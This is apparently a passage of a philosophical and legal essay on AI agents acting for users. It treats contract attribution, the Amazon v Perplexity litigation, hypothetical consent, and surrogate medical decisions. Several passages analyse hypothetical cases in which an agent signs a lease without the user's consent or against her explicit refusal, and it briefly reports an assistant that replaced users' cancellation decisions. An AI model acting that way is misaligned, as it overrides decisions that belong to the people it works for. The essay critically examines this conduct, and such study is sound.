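Lawmakers have let software form contracts without first settling whether it can be an agent in any of these senses. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters explained in their official comments that such a program is a tool with no volition of its own, and that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using it.

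The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. Under it, the parties to a contract may agree on whose acts an automated system performs. If they have not agreed, the model law attributes the acts to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

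There are good reasons not to ask whether anyone willed the particular contract. When a supermarket's computer orders four thousand tins of tomatoes overnight, the supplier cannot know what the buyer intended, and the buyer may have had no intention about that order at all. If the supermarket could cancel by showing that nobody had intended the order, it could keep the bargains that turned out well and escape the others. Contract law had also long judged agreements mainly by what people outwardly do. These rules therefore determine who bears the risk of using a machine, without settling whether a machine can act for someone.

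Courts sometimes still look to what a program's author knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. To decide whether one party had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court asked what that party's programmer had known when he wrote the program. This made sense because the program was deterministic and could follow only the rules he had given it, whereas nobody writes rules of this kind into a language model. The drafters of the 1999 act foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the law.

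### A proxy or a tool

The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody foresaw. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes acting "through" a proxy from acting "by means of" an instrument such as a map. In his view, proxies are autonomous agents, so Maya's software can be her proxy only if it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

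Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that there is no single scale of agency on which we could place it. He describes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is aiming at certain states in many different situations, and persisting when something interferes.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on what the designer built in.
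- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a goal.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which may require beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and approve or reject them.

A television has almost none of these. The language models Dung had in mind needed a prompt before they did anything and could only produce text, so they did badly on autonomy and efficacy. Maya's agent does better on both. After a single instruction it might watch the listings for weeks, and when it signs a lease it changes her legal position without anyone's help. It also has a goal and can plan a search. Intentionality is the most doubtful dimension. The agent could produce reasons for choosing Mill Lane, but people in the Lund experiment produced reasons for a choice they had not made, so giving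 reasons is weak evidence of having acted on them. Garcia-Godinez's account depends on this dimension in particular, because his proxy's reason for acting is that the principal has authorised the act.

Suppose Maya sets a maximum rent of £1,200 and the agent accepts a flat at £1,400. If the agent is a tool, Maya has accepted the flat at that price, just as someone who mistypes a quantity on a website has ordered that quantity. She can complain to the manufacturer, but she can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority.

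If the agent is a proxy, it has exceeded its authority, and Maya need not take the flat unless she gave the landlord reason to think the agent had that authority. The landlord could then demand compensation from the agent, as the tenant did in *Collen v Wright*, but the agent has no money. A court also could not enforce a duty of loyalty to Maya against the agent.

A third possibility is that the company running the agent is Maya's proxy, and the software is the company's tool. This seems the most workable answer when a company runs the agent, because a company can accept a role, owe duties and pay damages. The limits Maya set would protect her, and she could hold the company responsible for breaching them. However, the company might refuse the role in its terms of service, and this answer fits badly if Maya runs the software on her own computer with nobody else in charge of it.

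### Blocking a user's agent

The same uncertainty affects a dispute about whether websites may turn agents away. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, by Cameron Pattison and colleagues, argues that a user who may use a website should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent she has authorised, because the agent is only exercising her right. The paper compares the agent to a person who makes decisions for a hospital patient. Shutting that person out would stop the patient from exercising her own authority. By the same reasoning, a website that blocks Maya's agent stops Maya from exercising her right to use the site.

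The comparison is not very close, because the patient has no other way to exercise her authority, while most shoppers could visit the website themselves. It works better for a blind customer who finds the site unusable, or for Maya over the Atlantic. Pattison and colleagues also consider the objection that websites may forbid customers to share their accounts. They reply that a friend who borrows an account gets something he might have paid for, while an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer. This is true of the agent, but the company behind it may profit from every visit.

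Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser, which the user chooses and a website should not be able to dictate. This fits poorly with their first comparison, to a patient's representative, because a representative exercises judgement and a browser does not. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that AI agents need new rules precisely because agents choose among options and weigh trade-offs. The difference also affects what a website may ask. Users don't have to show that their browser has authority to act for them, but a website can reasonably ask a representative whom he represents. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents should identify themselves and be able to show that a user has authorised them.

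The platforms mainly reply that they own their servers and can decide whom to serve. American competition law imposes no general duty to help rivals, and many platforms are developing their own agents. Pattison and colleagues answer that they want to change the law, and that platforms already have to accept ad blockers and screen readers. They would let a platform restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or excessive traffic, but only by the least restrictive means available, and never to protect itself from competition.

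Ownership probably counts for more than this. A small bookseller who wants to deal with her customers in person should not have to prove that their agents would do damage. But the argument from ownership is weaker for a platform that people can hardly avoid, because such a platform can decide how much of their lives they may delegate.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The leading lawsuit began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It had a helpful precedent from 2016, in which a federal appeals court held, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords. In March 2026 a district judge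 ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon, but the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* described the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. Amazon had argued that the assistant acts autonomously and that its acts are Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout.

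The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so someone else had to be accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

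The ruling was narrow and does not settle the question of attribution for Maya. The judges were interpreting a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about such laws against liability. They were also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's acts in other ways, and whether Perplexity would count as accessing Amazon if it exercised more control. The judges also said that nothing in the ruling prevents Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

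Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to its contracts, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocking Meta's agent Muse, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Muse's users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate conditions customers have agreed to. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, which is a failing by Pattison and colleagues' standards too.

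*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December the judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

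Contract law shifts the question from who is acting to what a customer can authorise. If Amazon's conditions allow a customer to shop only in person, she has no power to shop through an agent, and so cannot give that power to Perplexity or Meta. Pattison and colleagues would reply that Amazon should not be free to set such a condition. They may be right, but they would need to argue this from the power of platforms, because it does not follow from the nature of delegation.

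### A clause that Maya never considered

Now suppose the lease renews for a second year unless the tenant gives three months' notice. Maya has never thought about renewal.

If Maya gave the order, she told the agent to accept this flat, which it could not do without accepting the landlord's lease. Her order implicitly covers the lease's ordinary clauses. She would also have been bound by them if she had signed the lease herself, even without reading it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of a contract for a cigarette machine because she had signed it, though she had not read it. Maya intentionally rents the flat through her agent. She also agrees to the renewal clause, but only in the way that the café owner agreed to the small print.

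The mandate takes more interpretation, because Maya set only three terms and the agent has to judge what else she would want. Renewal clauses are common, and she can escape this one by sending a letter, so the agent could reasonably believe that she would accept it. If the lease also made the tenant pay for a new roof, the flat would still meet her three terms. But she presumably set a maximum rent because she had limited money, and a sensible human proxy would realise that she had not authorised him to agree to that expense. On Hobbes's account, she would not be the author of that lease.

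The landlord may still be able to hold Maya to the clause. The rules on electronic agents attribute the signature to her, and the landlord never saw her mandate. Under the UNCITRAL model law, she could object that she did not expect the agent to accept the clause and that he should have known this. He might answer that he thought she had read the lease, since nothing about it suggested otherwise. If he succeeds, the law will bind her to a clause she neither chose nor authorised, and she will have to seek compensation from the company that runs the agent.

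### Saying "fine" afterwards

In the prediction version, Maya lands, finds a message about her new flat and replies "fine". She may have ratified the lease, but her reply doesn't automatically count as ratification.

Her agent used her name, but it signed as Maya rather than on her behalf, which causes a difficulty. In *Brook v Hook* (1871), a man had forged another's signature on a promissory note, and the victim, who wanted to save him from prosecution, wrote that he would be responsible for it. The English court held that the victim could not ratify the signature, because a forger does not claim to be acting for anyone. American law more readily allows people to adopt such signatures, and some would say that everyone expects an assistant with access to an account to sign in the account owner's name. But this does not mean that everyone expects it to sign things the owner never mentioned.

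Maya also has to know what she is adopting. If the message says only that she has a flat in Mill Lane, her "fine" does not adopt a repair clause she has never heard of. She has to understand, too, that the matter is still open, because ratifying, like consenting on Raz's definition, seems to require the belief that one's reply makes a difference. If Maya believes that the lease already binds her, "fine" may express only resignation.

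Suppose she has read the whole lease, knows that she could refuse, and wants the flat. Her "fine" is then an act of will, and she has chosen the flat, but she chose it when she landed. The law may backdate her choice to the previous evening to settle who owes rent from when, but this does not change what she did that evening. Until she replied, she could still have written "certainly not", and it would be strange if her reply the next day determined whether she had acted over the Atlantic. Garcia-Godinez's account gives the same result. It might allow authorisation and execution to come in either order, but his proxy acts because the principal has authorised him, and the agent could not have acted on an authorisation that did not yet exist.

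Maya's reply also need not end her complaint against the company. Under the *Restatement*, an agent cannot rely on a ratification against a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss. If Maya keeps the flat because a dispute with the landlord would cost more than the rent, she can still ask the company to compensate her for what its agent cost her. Even if she is delighted, we can still ask whether gratitude afterwards can justify what the agent did.

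Hobbes allowed a guardian to act for someone who had lost his reason, but the ward became the author of the guardian's acts only if he recovered and judged them reasonable. This arrangement makes sense because the guardian cannot ask the ward in the meantime. Maya was unreachable only because she had switched off her phone. Before she boarded, the company could have asked her what its agent should do if a flat came up.

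## Whether consent a person would have given can stand in for consent

The company might answer that it did not need to ask, because it already knew what Maya would say. It would then rely on hypothetical consent, which is consent a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) gives three examples in which people naturally appeal to it. A doctor gives an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have agreed if she had been awake. A government claims authority over people who never accepted it, because they would have accepted it if they had been rational. A bystander stops a man who doesn't speak the bystander's language from crossing an unstable bridge, because the man would have agreed if he had known about the danger.

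The man at the bridge doesn't know a relevant fact, and the citizens supposedly lack good sense, but Maya simply can't be reached because she has no phone signal. In the prediction version, the company has to claim only that Maya, as she is, would have accepted the flat if asked. If hypothetical consent can ever replace actual consent, it should be able to in this case.

### An unused power

The best-known objection is that the power to consent has no effect until somebody uses it. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), raised it against John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two poker players notice mid-hand that the pack is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses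 because he is about to win. He would surely have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. But he never did, so he is not breaking an agreement. The argument against him is that abandoning the hand is fair, which would be true whatever he would have said beforehand.

Sometimes the fact that a person would have agreed to a rule does not even point to a good argument for it. The player might have accepted the rule only because his opponent insisted on it and he badly wanted a game. In that case, Dworkin thinks he was lucky that nobody brought the rule up.

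Enoch applies the objection to consent. Water that would have been there if things had been different does not relieve thirst, and a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) gives an example closer to Maya's case. If a woman agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden, he can demand the money. If he weeds it without asking and then tells her she would have agreed to that price, she owes him nothing, even if he is right. Maya's agent has likewise arranged something she would have agreed to, and it now expects her to pay the rent.

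### The reasons behind a "yes"

Another objection starts from the reasons why the unconscious woman would have consented. Presumably she wants to go on living and cares about particular people and projects. These already seem to be good reasons for the doctor to treat her. Enoch formulates this objection as the "transitivity argument". In his terms, the "upshot" is whatever hypothetical consent is meant to establish, such as that the doctor may give the transfusion, and the "underlying reasons" are whatever would lead the person to consent.

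1. The upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the upshot.

Denying the second step means saying that the woman would consent for no reason. This is hard to believe, because we imagine her awake precisely so that she can respond to her reasons. The third step looks weaker, because "in virtue of" can change its meaning. A patient might consent only because she obeys anyone in a white coat. Her obedience would explain her "yes" without counting in favour of the transfusion, so the argument would move from a psychological cause to a moral conclusion. Enoch accepts that the argument may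 fail in such cases, but the patient who wants to live has a good reason to consent.

A weaker claim is that hypothetical consent is evidence that an act is right. Christians who ask what Jesus would do may think only that he would do what is right, not that his doing it would make it right. Similarly, a forecast that Maya would accept the flat is good evidence that it suits her. But the company would then have to defend the lease on the merits of the flat, and actual consent does more than provide evidence of merits.

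### Will and reason

Enoch combines the two objections using a distinction from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Some theories appeal to consent because it shows that a person's will is engaged, and others because it shows what she has reason to accept. If Maya's would-be consent is supposed to matter because it shows her will is engaged, Dworkin's objection applies, since her will would have been engaged but was not. If it is supposed to matter because it shows what she has reason to accept, the transitivity argument applies, and we can consider her reasons directly.

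Stark accepts that hypothetical consent does not engage the will, but she thinks it can still justify principles. On her reading of Rawls, the principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions. The parties in his imagined meeting do not detect principles that were already just, so the justification depends on their choice. However, this choice shows only that people have reason to follow the principles, not that anyone is entitled to force them to. An operation against a patient's will is not voluntary, however good her reasons for having it.

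This defence helps the company very little. Nobody thinks that an idealised Maya's willingness to sign a lease in Mill Lane makes the lease just. Stark's distinction does suggest a proper use for the forecast, as a good argument to put to Maya for taking the flat, but the forecast would not justify holding her to a lease she had not accepted.

### When the reason for consenting does not matter

Enoch himself answers the transitivity argument by accepting the fourth step and rejecting the move to the fifth. Suppose a biological process depends on a substance being soluble in water, and any of three physical structures would make it soluble. This particular substance is soluble because it has the second structure. But "it is soluble" explains the process better than "it has the second structure", because either of the other two would have served equally well. Philosophers call a property like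 this multiply realisable. It can explain things even though it always rests on something more basic.

Actual consent counts even when people give it for bad reasons, and the same may be true of consent they would have given. An unconscious woman might have agreed to treatment because she feared death, because she trusts doctors blindly, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If a doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not in cases where she would have refused, then the permission depends on whether she would have consented, not on why.

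The reply shows only that hypothetical consent can sometimes count, and it is more convincing for some conditions than for others. It works well for "if she had been awake" or "if he had known about the bridge". It works less well for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational citizen would accept may just be asking what there is good reason to accept. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better relies on a condition of this more doubtful kind. The company's condition is of the safer kind, and its claim doesn't depend on whether Maya would have wanted the flat for its light or for the short walk to work.

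Dworkin's objection needs a different answer, because multiple realisability does not turn an unused power into a used one. Enoch's test for whether something hypothetical can replace something actual is to ask why we wanted the actual thing. People want water to quench their thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. The replacement may work for a theory that defines red things as those that look red. Because red things may not look red in bad light, the theory can be revised to refer to how they would look to a normal observer in good light, provided that this fits whatever made the theory attractive. For consent, we have to ask why people want it, and Enoch expects more than one answer.

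### Five patients

To find out, Enoch compares five patients who all need a blood transfusion to survive.

- The conscious Christian Scientist refuses because the transfusion is against her religion, to which she is deeply committed.
- The conscious anxious patient refuses because he is afraid of needles.
- The unconscious Christian Scientist would refuse for the same religious reason if she were awake.
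- The unconscious anxious patient would refuse out of the same fear if he were awake.
- The plain unconscious patient has no objection and would happily agree.

Enoch thinks the doctor may treat both the plain unconscious patient and the unconscious anxious one. He is unsure about the other three, but he is confident that treating either Christian Scientist is worse than treating the corresponding anxious patient.

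The obvious explanations do not account for the difference between the unconscious Christian Scientist and the unconscious anxious patient. Both would have refused if awake, and we can suppose that neither would have refused if fully rational. Both might also be glad afterwards to be alive, since the Christian Scientist's religion might forbid her to accept a transfusion but not teach that it is bad to have had one. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that surviving in this way would be bad for the believer. Enoch replies that she might admit that surviving would be good for her and still hold that the transfusion is forbidden.

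Enoch's own explanation is that the refusals differ in depth. The Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment, whereas the anxious man may regard his fear as something that happens to him and would like to be rid of it. Enoch makes this more precise using Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Giving the Christian Scientist blood is, in his words, "an assault on her very self", even when she is unconscious. The anxious man's objection is shallower, so the main difficulty is gone once he is unconscious and nobody has to hold him down.

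One could reply that the patient's deep commitments, not his hypothetical consent, now explain what the doctor should do. Enoch points out that the content of the commitment still does not matter, since a different religion that forbade transfusions would have the same effect. He also describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as the first but would give in and ask for the blood if he were awake and facing death. This patient's commitments are a reason to withhold the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent is a reason to give it. Enoch thinks his case differs both from the steadfast believer's and from that of someone with no religious objection. If he is right, what a person would choose and what he is committed to both matter. But the example is weak support for this, because Enoch admits that he has no clear view about what the doctor should do. He adds that he hardly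 minds which explanation is correct, since a defender of hypothetical consent can get most of what she wants from deep commitments.

The difference between the two explanations would matter to an engineer because they require different predictors. A system that learns what people do when tempted will predict that the weak-willed believer says yes, while one that learns what he stands for will predict that he would be ashamed of having said it.

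### Who has the last say

Consent must do more than protect people from treatment that goes against their deep commitments, as an example from Enoch shows. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He is touched, but occasionally he insists that it is his body and his life, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. He has no deep commitments about salt, but he should have the last say about whether it goes on his dinner.

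This is the distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Treating someone as she would have wished can be a way of respecting what she cares about most deeply. But if the decision about the salt is the father's, his daughter has to respect the one he makes, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions. On this account, Dworkin was right about sovereignty, and the doctors who ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted are right about non-alienation.

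The two values also explain the judgements about the five patients.

| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is non-alienation at stake? | Enoch's view of treating the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes | The most problematic case |
| Conscious anxious patient | Yes | No | Problematic, but less so |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Not in the same way | Yes | Still problematic |
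| Unconscious anxious patient | Not in the same way | No | Permissible |
| Plain unconscious patient | Not in the same way | No | Permissible |

In some matters, sovereignty is so important that hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent. If a person has refused sex, the claim that she would have consented under other conditions cannot make it permissible. Nearly the same is true of politics. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, though Enoch thinks that governing this way would count in its favour.

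Arthur Kuflik, in a chapter of Miller and Wertheimer's *The ethics of consent* (2010), also connects hypothetical consent with autonomy. Enoch objects that Kuflik does not separate the two values, and so never explains how a person could exercise authority over a decision that nobody made. But Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent can matter without settling whether an act is permissible. It might make a wrong less serious, as a boxer's consent makes a punch less wrong even if boxing is wrong.

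### A predictor that is never wrong

Real predictors of people's choices, including the preference predictors researchers have proposed for hospital patients, make mistakes. But suppose Maya's agent has one that is never wrong about what she would choose.

Even a perfect predictor of people's choices could leave them feeling alienated from what is done for them, because people sometimes choose against their own commitments. Suppose Maya would have taken this flat to impress her sister, against her own policy. A forecast that she would take it is correct, but she may still feel alienated from the result, as the weak-willed Christian Scientist may after his transfusion.

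How an agent gets a result can also alienate the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a user can share responsibility for what a well-aligned agent does, but may be unable to identify with its acts if they are far riskier or more cautious than her own would be. The agent might secure the flat Maya would have chosen by offering a year's rent in advance, which she would never have done. A predictor would therefore have to be right about the means as well as the result.

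In the later paper *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch argues that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in a certain way. Maya might search in only one district because landlords elsewhere used to turn away people of her background. Greater accuracy would not remove this problem, since even a perfect predictor would reproduce her preference. But her own choice would have had the same flaw, so the objection is not specific to acting on a prediction.

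If we set these complications aside, the prediction version satisfies non-alienation. But this is a weak test that many flats would pass, because few people have deep commitments about whether to live in Mill Lane or the next street. The purpose of asking Maya about the lease must be largely to give her the last say.

### Whether sovereignty lapses when nobody can reach her

Enoch says that sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious. The company could argue that the same was true of Maya at eleven o'clock, when she could not make a decision for anyone to respect.

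However, a person generally keeps her authority over something when she is out of reach. A friend who repaints a woman's bedroom while she is away has taken a decision that was hers, even if he picked exactly the colour she would have chosen. Enoch himself notes that unconsciousness makes a transfusion easier to justify, but not sex. He suggests that the cases differ because a transfusion serves a powerful interest of the patient's own and may require only that she does not object, whereas sovereignty is especially important in sex, which may require a positive wish.

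A lease falls somewhere between the two. The agent means to benefit Maya, but her life does not depend on getting this flat. A lease is also a contract, and Enoch remarks that contracts, too, seem to involve sovereignty much more than non-alienation. Failing to object to a contract does not normally count as agreeing to it. In the prediction version, nobody has overruled Maya, but the agent has made a decision that was hers to make, so sovereignty is not satisfied.

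Maya also did not give the decision away by letting the company study her. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people's consent to the use of their data makes it possible to build synthetic versions of them that act against their values. A perfect predictor would avoid that harm. But if Maya let the company train it on her messages, she gave the company permission to learn what she would choose, not to choose for her.

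Enoch reports an example from unpublished work by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague who is away would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The agent therefore has to predict both whether Maya would say yes to the flat and how she would feel if it signed without her "yes". Enoch suggests handling such cases by asking what an ideal adviser would recommend for the person as she actually is. If Maya cares about choosing her own home, the adviser might well say that she should have this flat if she accepts it, but that the agent should not accept it for her. In that case, signing could fail even the test of non-alienation.

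If Maya is more relaxed than the colleague, the company has a better defence. But someone who would not mind others deciding for her has not given them the right to do so. Similarly, even if the gardener's customer were an easy-going woman who would have paid willingly, she would not owe him the money.

### When Maya has already said no

In the override version, sovereignty is clearly at stake because the agent goes against a decision Maya has made. The perfect predictor doesn't help the agent, since it would have predicted her refusal. The agent has to appeal to a different Maya, who has lived in the flat for six months and grown fond of it.

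Dworkin's example of a painting shows what is wrong with this. On Monday, its owner does not know that it is valuable and would have sold it for $100. Once he learns of its value on Tuesday, a buyer cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have agreed on Monday. The buyer appeals to what the owner would have said earlier, and Maya's agent to what she would say later, but both try to use what a person would say in other circumstances against what that person says now.

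If Maya refused on a whim, the agent violates only her sovereignty, and her case is like the conscious anxious patient's. If she refused because she had spent years campaigning against that landlord's evictions, the agent also violates non-alienation, and her case is closer to the conscious Christian Scientist's. In both cases, she would still have a complaint even if she later grew fond of the flat.

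A refusal can, however, rest on a mistake. The man walking towards the unstable bridge has not decided to fall into the river, and stopping him until an interpreter is found lets him decide whether to cross once he understands the danger. Enoch also discusses a composer whose score seems to contain a slip. Someone who corrects it may be respecting the composer's sovereignty, because she presumably did not mean to write that note. If she is in the room and insists that she did, the person correcting it may have other reasons to change the note, but can no longer claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Maya's agent might likewise be right to query a "no" that she seems to have sent to the wrong landlord. In the override version it has no such excuse, because she had seen the offer and meant to refuse it.

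The cancellation letters in *When History Overrides Intent* are another such case. Participants who came to prefer suspending the investment may not have been alienated from the outcome, but the assistant had still replaced the decision they had asked it to carry out.

### Whether perfect prediction leaves anything to respect

The best case for the company starts from Dworkin's concession that a doctor may rely on what an unconscious man would have said about a transfusion. Because the man's will was already inclined that way, he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". Maya seems to have lost nothing either. If the agent had been able to ask her, she would have ended up with the same lease, at the same rent, on the same evening.

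People have good practical reasons for wanting the last say, since others misjudge them or have interests of their own. Neither reason applies here if the predictor is perfect and we suppose that the company took no commission. Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because it usually goes together with non-alienation. If it matters only for that reason, it is a safeguard that a perfect predictor makes unnecessary. Doing nothing would not have given Maya a say either, because she would have lost the flat to the other applicant at midnight without choosing to.

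This is a serious argument, but it would apply equally well if Maya's phone had been on. Suppose she is at her kitchen table with the lease open, about to accept. The predictor has already established that she will, so the agent signs a few seconds before she can. She gets exactly what she was going to choose, but she could still reasonably say that it was not the agent's place to sign. If prediction left nothing to respect, she would have no complaint. The argument would also let the landlord sign on Maya's behalf if he had an equally good predictor, because it depends only on how accurately her decision is predicted, while sovereignty concerns who makes it.

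In the earlier case, three flats attract her equally. If nothing settles which she would take until she chooses, even a perfect predictor has nothing to predict. If something does settle it, it may only be a habit of picking the first name on a list, which nobody is obliged to respect. If she had picked the first flat herself, others would have had to respect her choice, but only because she had made it, so a prediction of what she would have picked gives them nothing to respect.

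In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), Enoch assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, if the person's own values and choices shape it to a considerable extent. A perfect predictor could give Maya a life shaped by her values, but the more decisions it made for her, the less her choices would shape that life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an extreme case in which a system far more capable than people offers to spare them the fatigue of deciding anything, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. The paper argues that they would lose the ability to determine their own goals. If the system were also a perfect predictor, they would get the government they would have elected, but they would be living under the dictatorship Enoch describes, even though none of its policies were unpopular.

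Maya's loss may be modest, since the agent decided only one lease, and the accuracy of the forecast does make the loss smaller. A woman whose husband always orders for her in restaurants, and always gets it right, has not lost control of her life, and she might find it tiresome if he asked. An agent that signed for a flat Maya would have hated would have wronged her twice, while this one wronged her at most once. The company can therefore reasonably say "We knew you would say yes" in mitigation, but that does not answer her complaint that she had not said yes.

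## Deciding for patients who cannot choose

Doctors often have to act without consent, because many patients cannot give it. Medicine has therefore worked out more carefully than any other field how to decide for somebody else. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher of 79, has caught pneumonia after a severe stroke and is unconscious. Her doctors have to decide within hours whether to put her on a ventilator. It would probably keep her alive, but she would probably never speak again.

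### Directives, substituted judgment and best interests

Doctors usually turn to three standards, in this order:

1. An advance directive is a statement that a person makes, while she has capacity, about the treatment she would want or refuse if she lost it. If Ruth has refused ventilation in circumstances like these, the doctors follow her refusal.
2. Without a directive, somebody who knows Ruth, usually a relative, uses substituted judgment and tries to decide as Ruth would have decided if she had capacity. Bioethicists call this person a surrogate.
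3. If nobody can tell what Ruth would have decided, the doctors and the surrogate do what is in her best interests, considering her chances of recovery, her pain and the life she could expect afterwards.

These standards correspond to the claims that Ruth chose her treatment, that she wanted it, and that it was good for her. When Ruth writes a directive, she exercises a normative power, so doctors who follow it respect her sovereignty. Substituted judgment relies on her hypothetical consent, which can reflect her deep commitments even though she has made no decision. The best-interests standard protects her welfare, and doctors can apply it even to a baby, who has never had a view about treatment.

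The law varies by country. In the United States, the Quinlan and Cruzan cases helped secure a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and a 1990 statute required that patients be told they can write an advance directive (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal binds doctors. Without one, they act in the patient's best interests, but they have to consider her past and present wishes when deciding what those interests are.

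Advance directives would settle many cases if people wrote them and doctors used them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that decades of effort have not persuaded enough people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get care that fits their goals. Doctors can lose track of wishes even when patients have expressed them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

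### How well relatives predict

Ruth left no directive, so the doctors ask her daughter what Ruth would want. To find out how reliable such answers are, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a person who still has capacity and ask what treatment she would want. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer, then compare the two. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had discussed her wishes with them.

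Newer results are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. In *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2022) found that people in older Swiss couples correctly judged their partners' wishes about three medical treatments 62% of the time. Unlike the 2006 review, they found that people tended to be more accurate when their partners had discussed their wishes with them, though couples who discuss death may also know each other better in other ways.

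*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 people in the same Swiss survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but on average they got only 1.9 of the three treatment questions right. When asked about their own preferences, 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had no hope of recovery, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve severe symptoms. Someone who gave the most common answer for everybody would therefore have got about 2.2 out of three. The partners could also answer "don't know", which probably lowered their score, but even so, they seem to have learned little from years of living together that an opinion poll would not have shown.

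Relatives at the bedside may also have aims other than predicting what the patient would say, which is what *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

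### Predicting from a population or from a person

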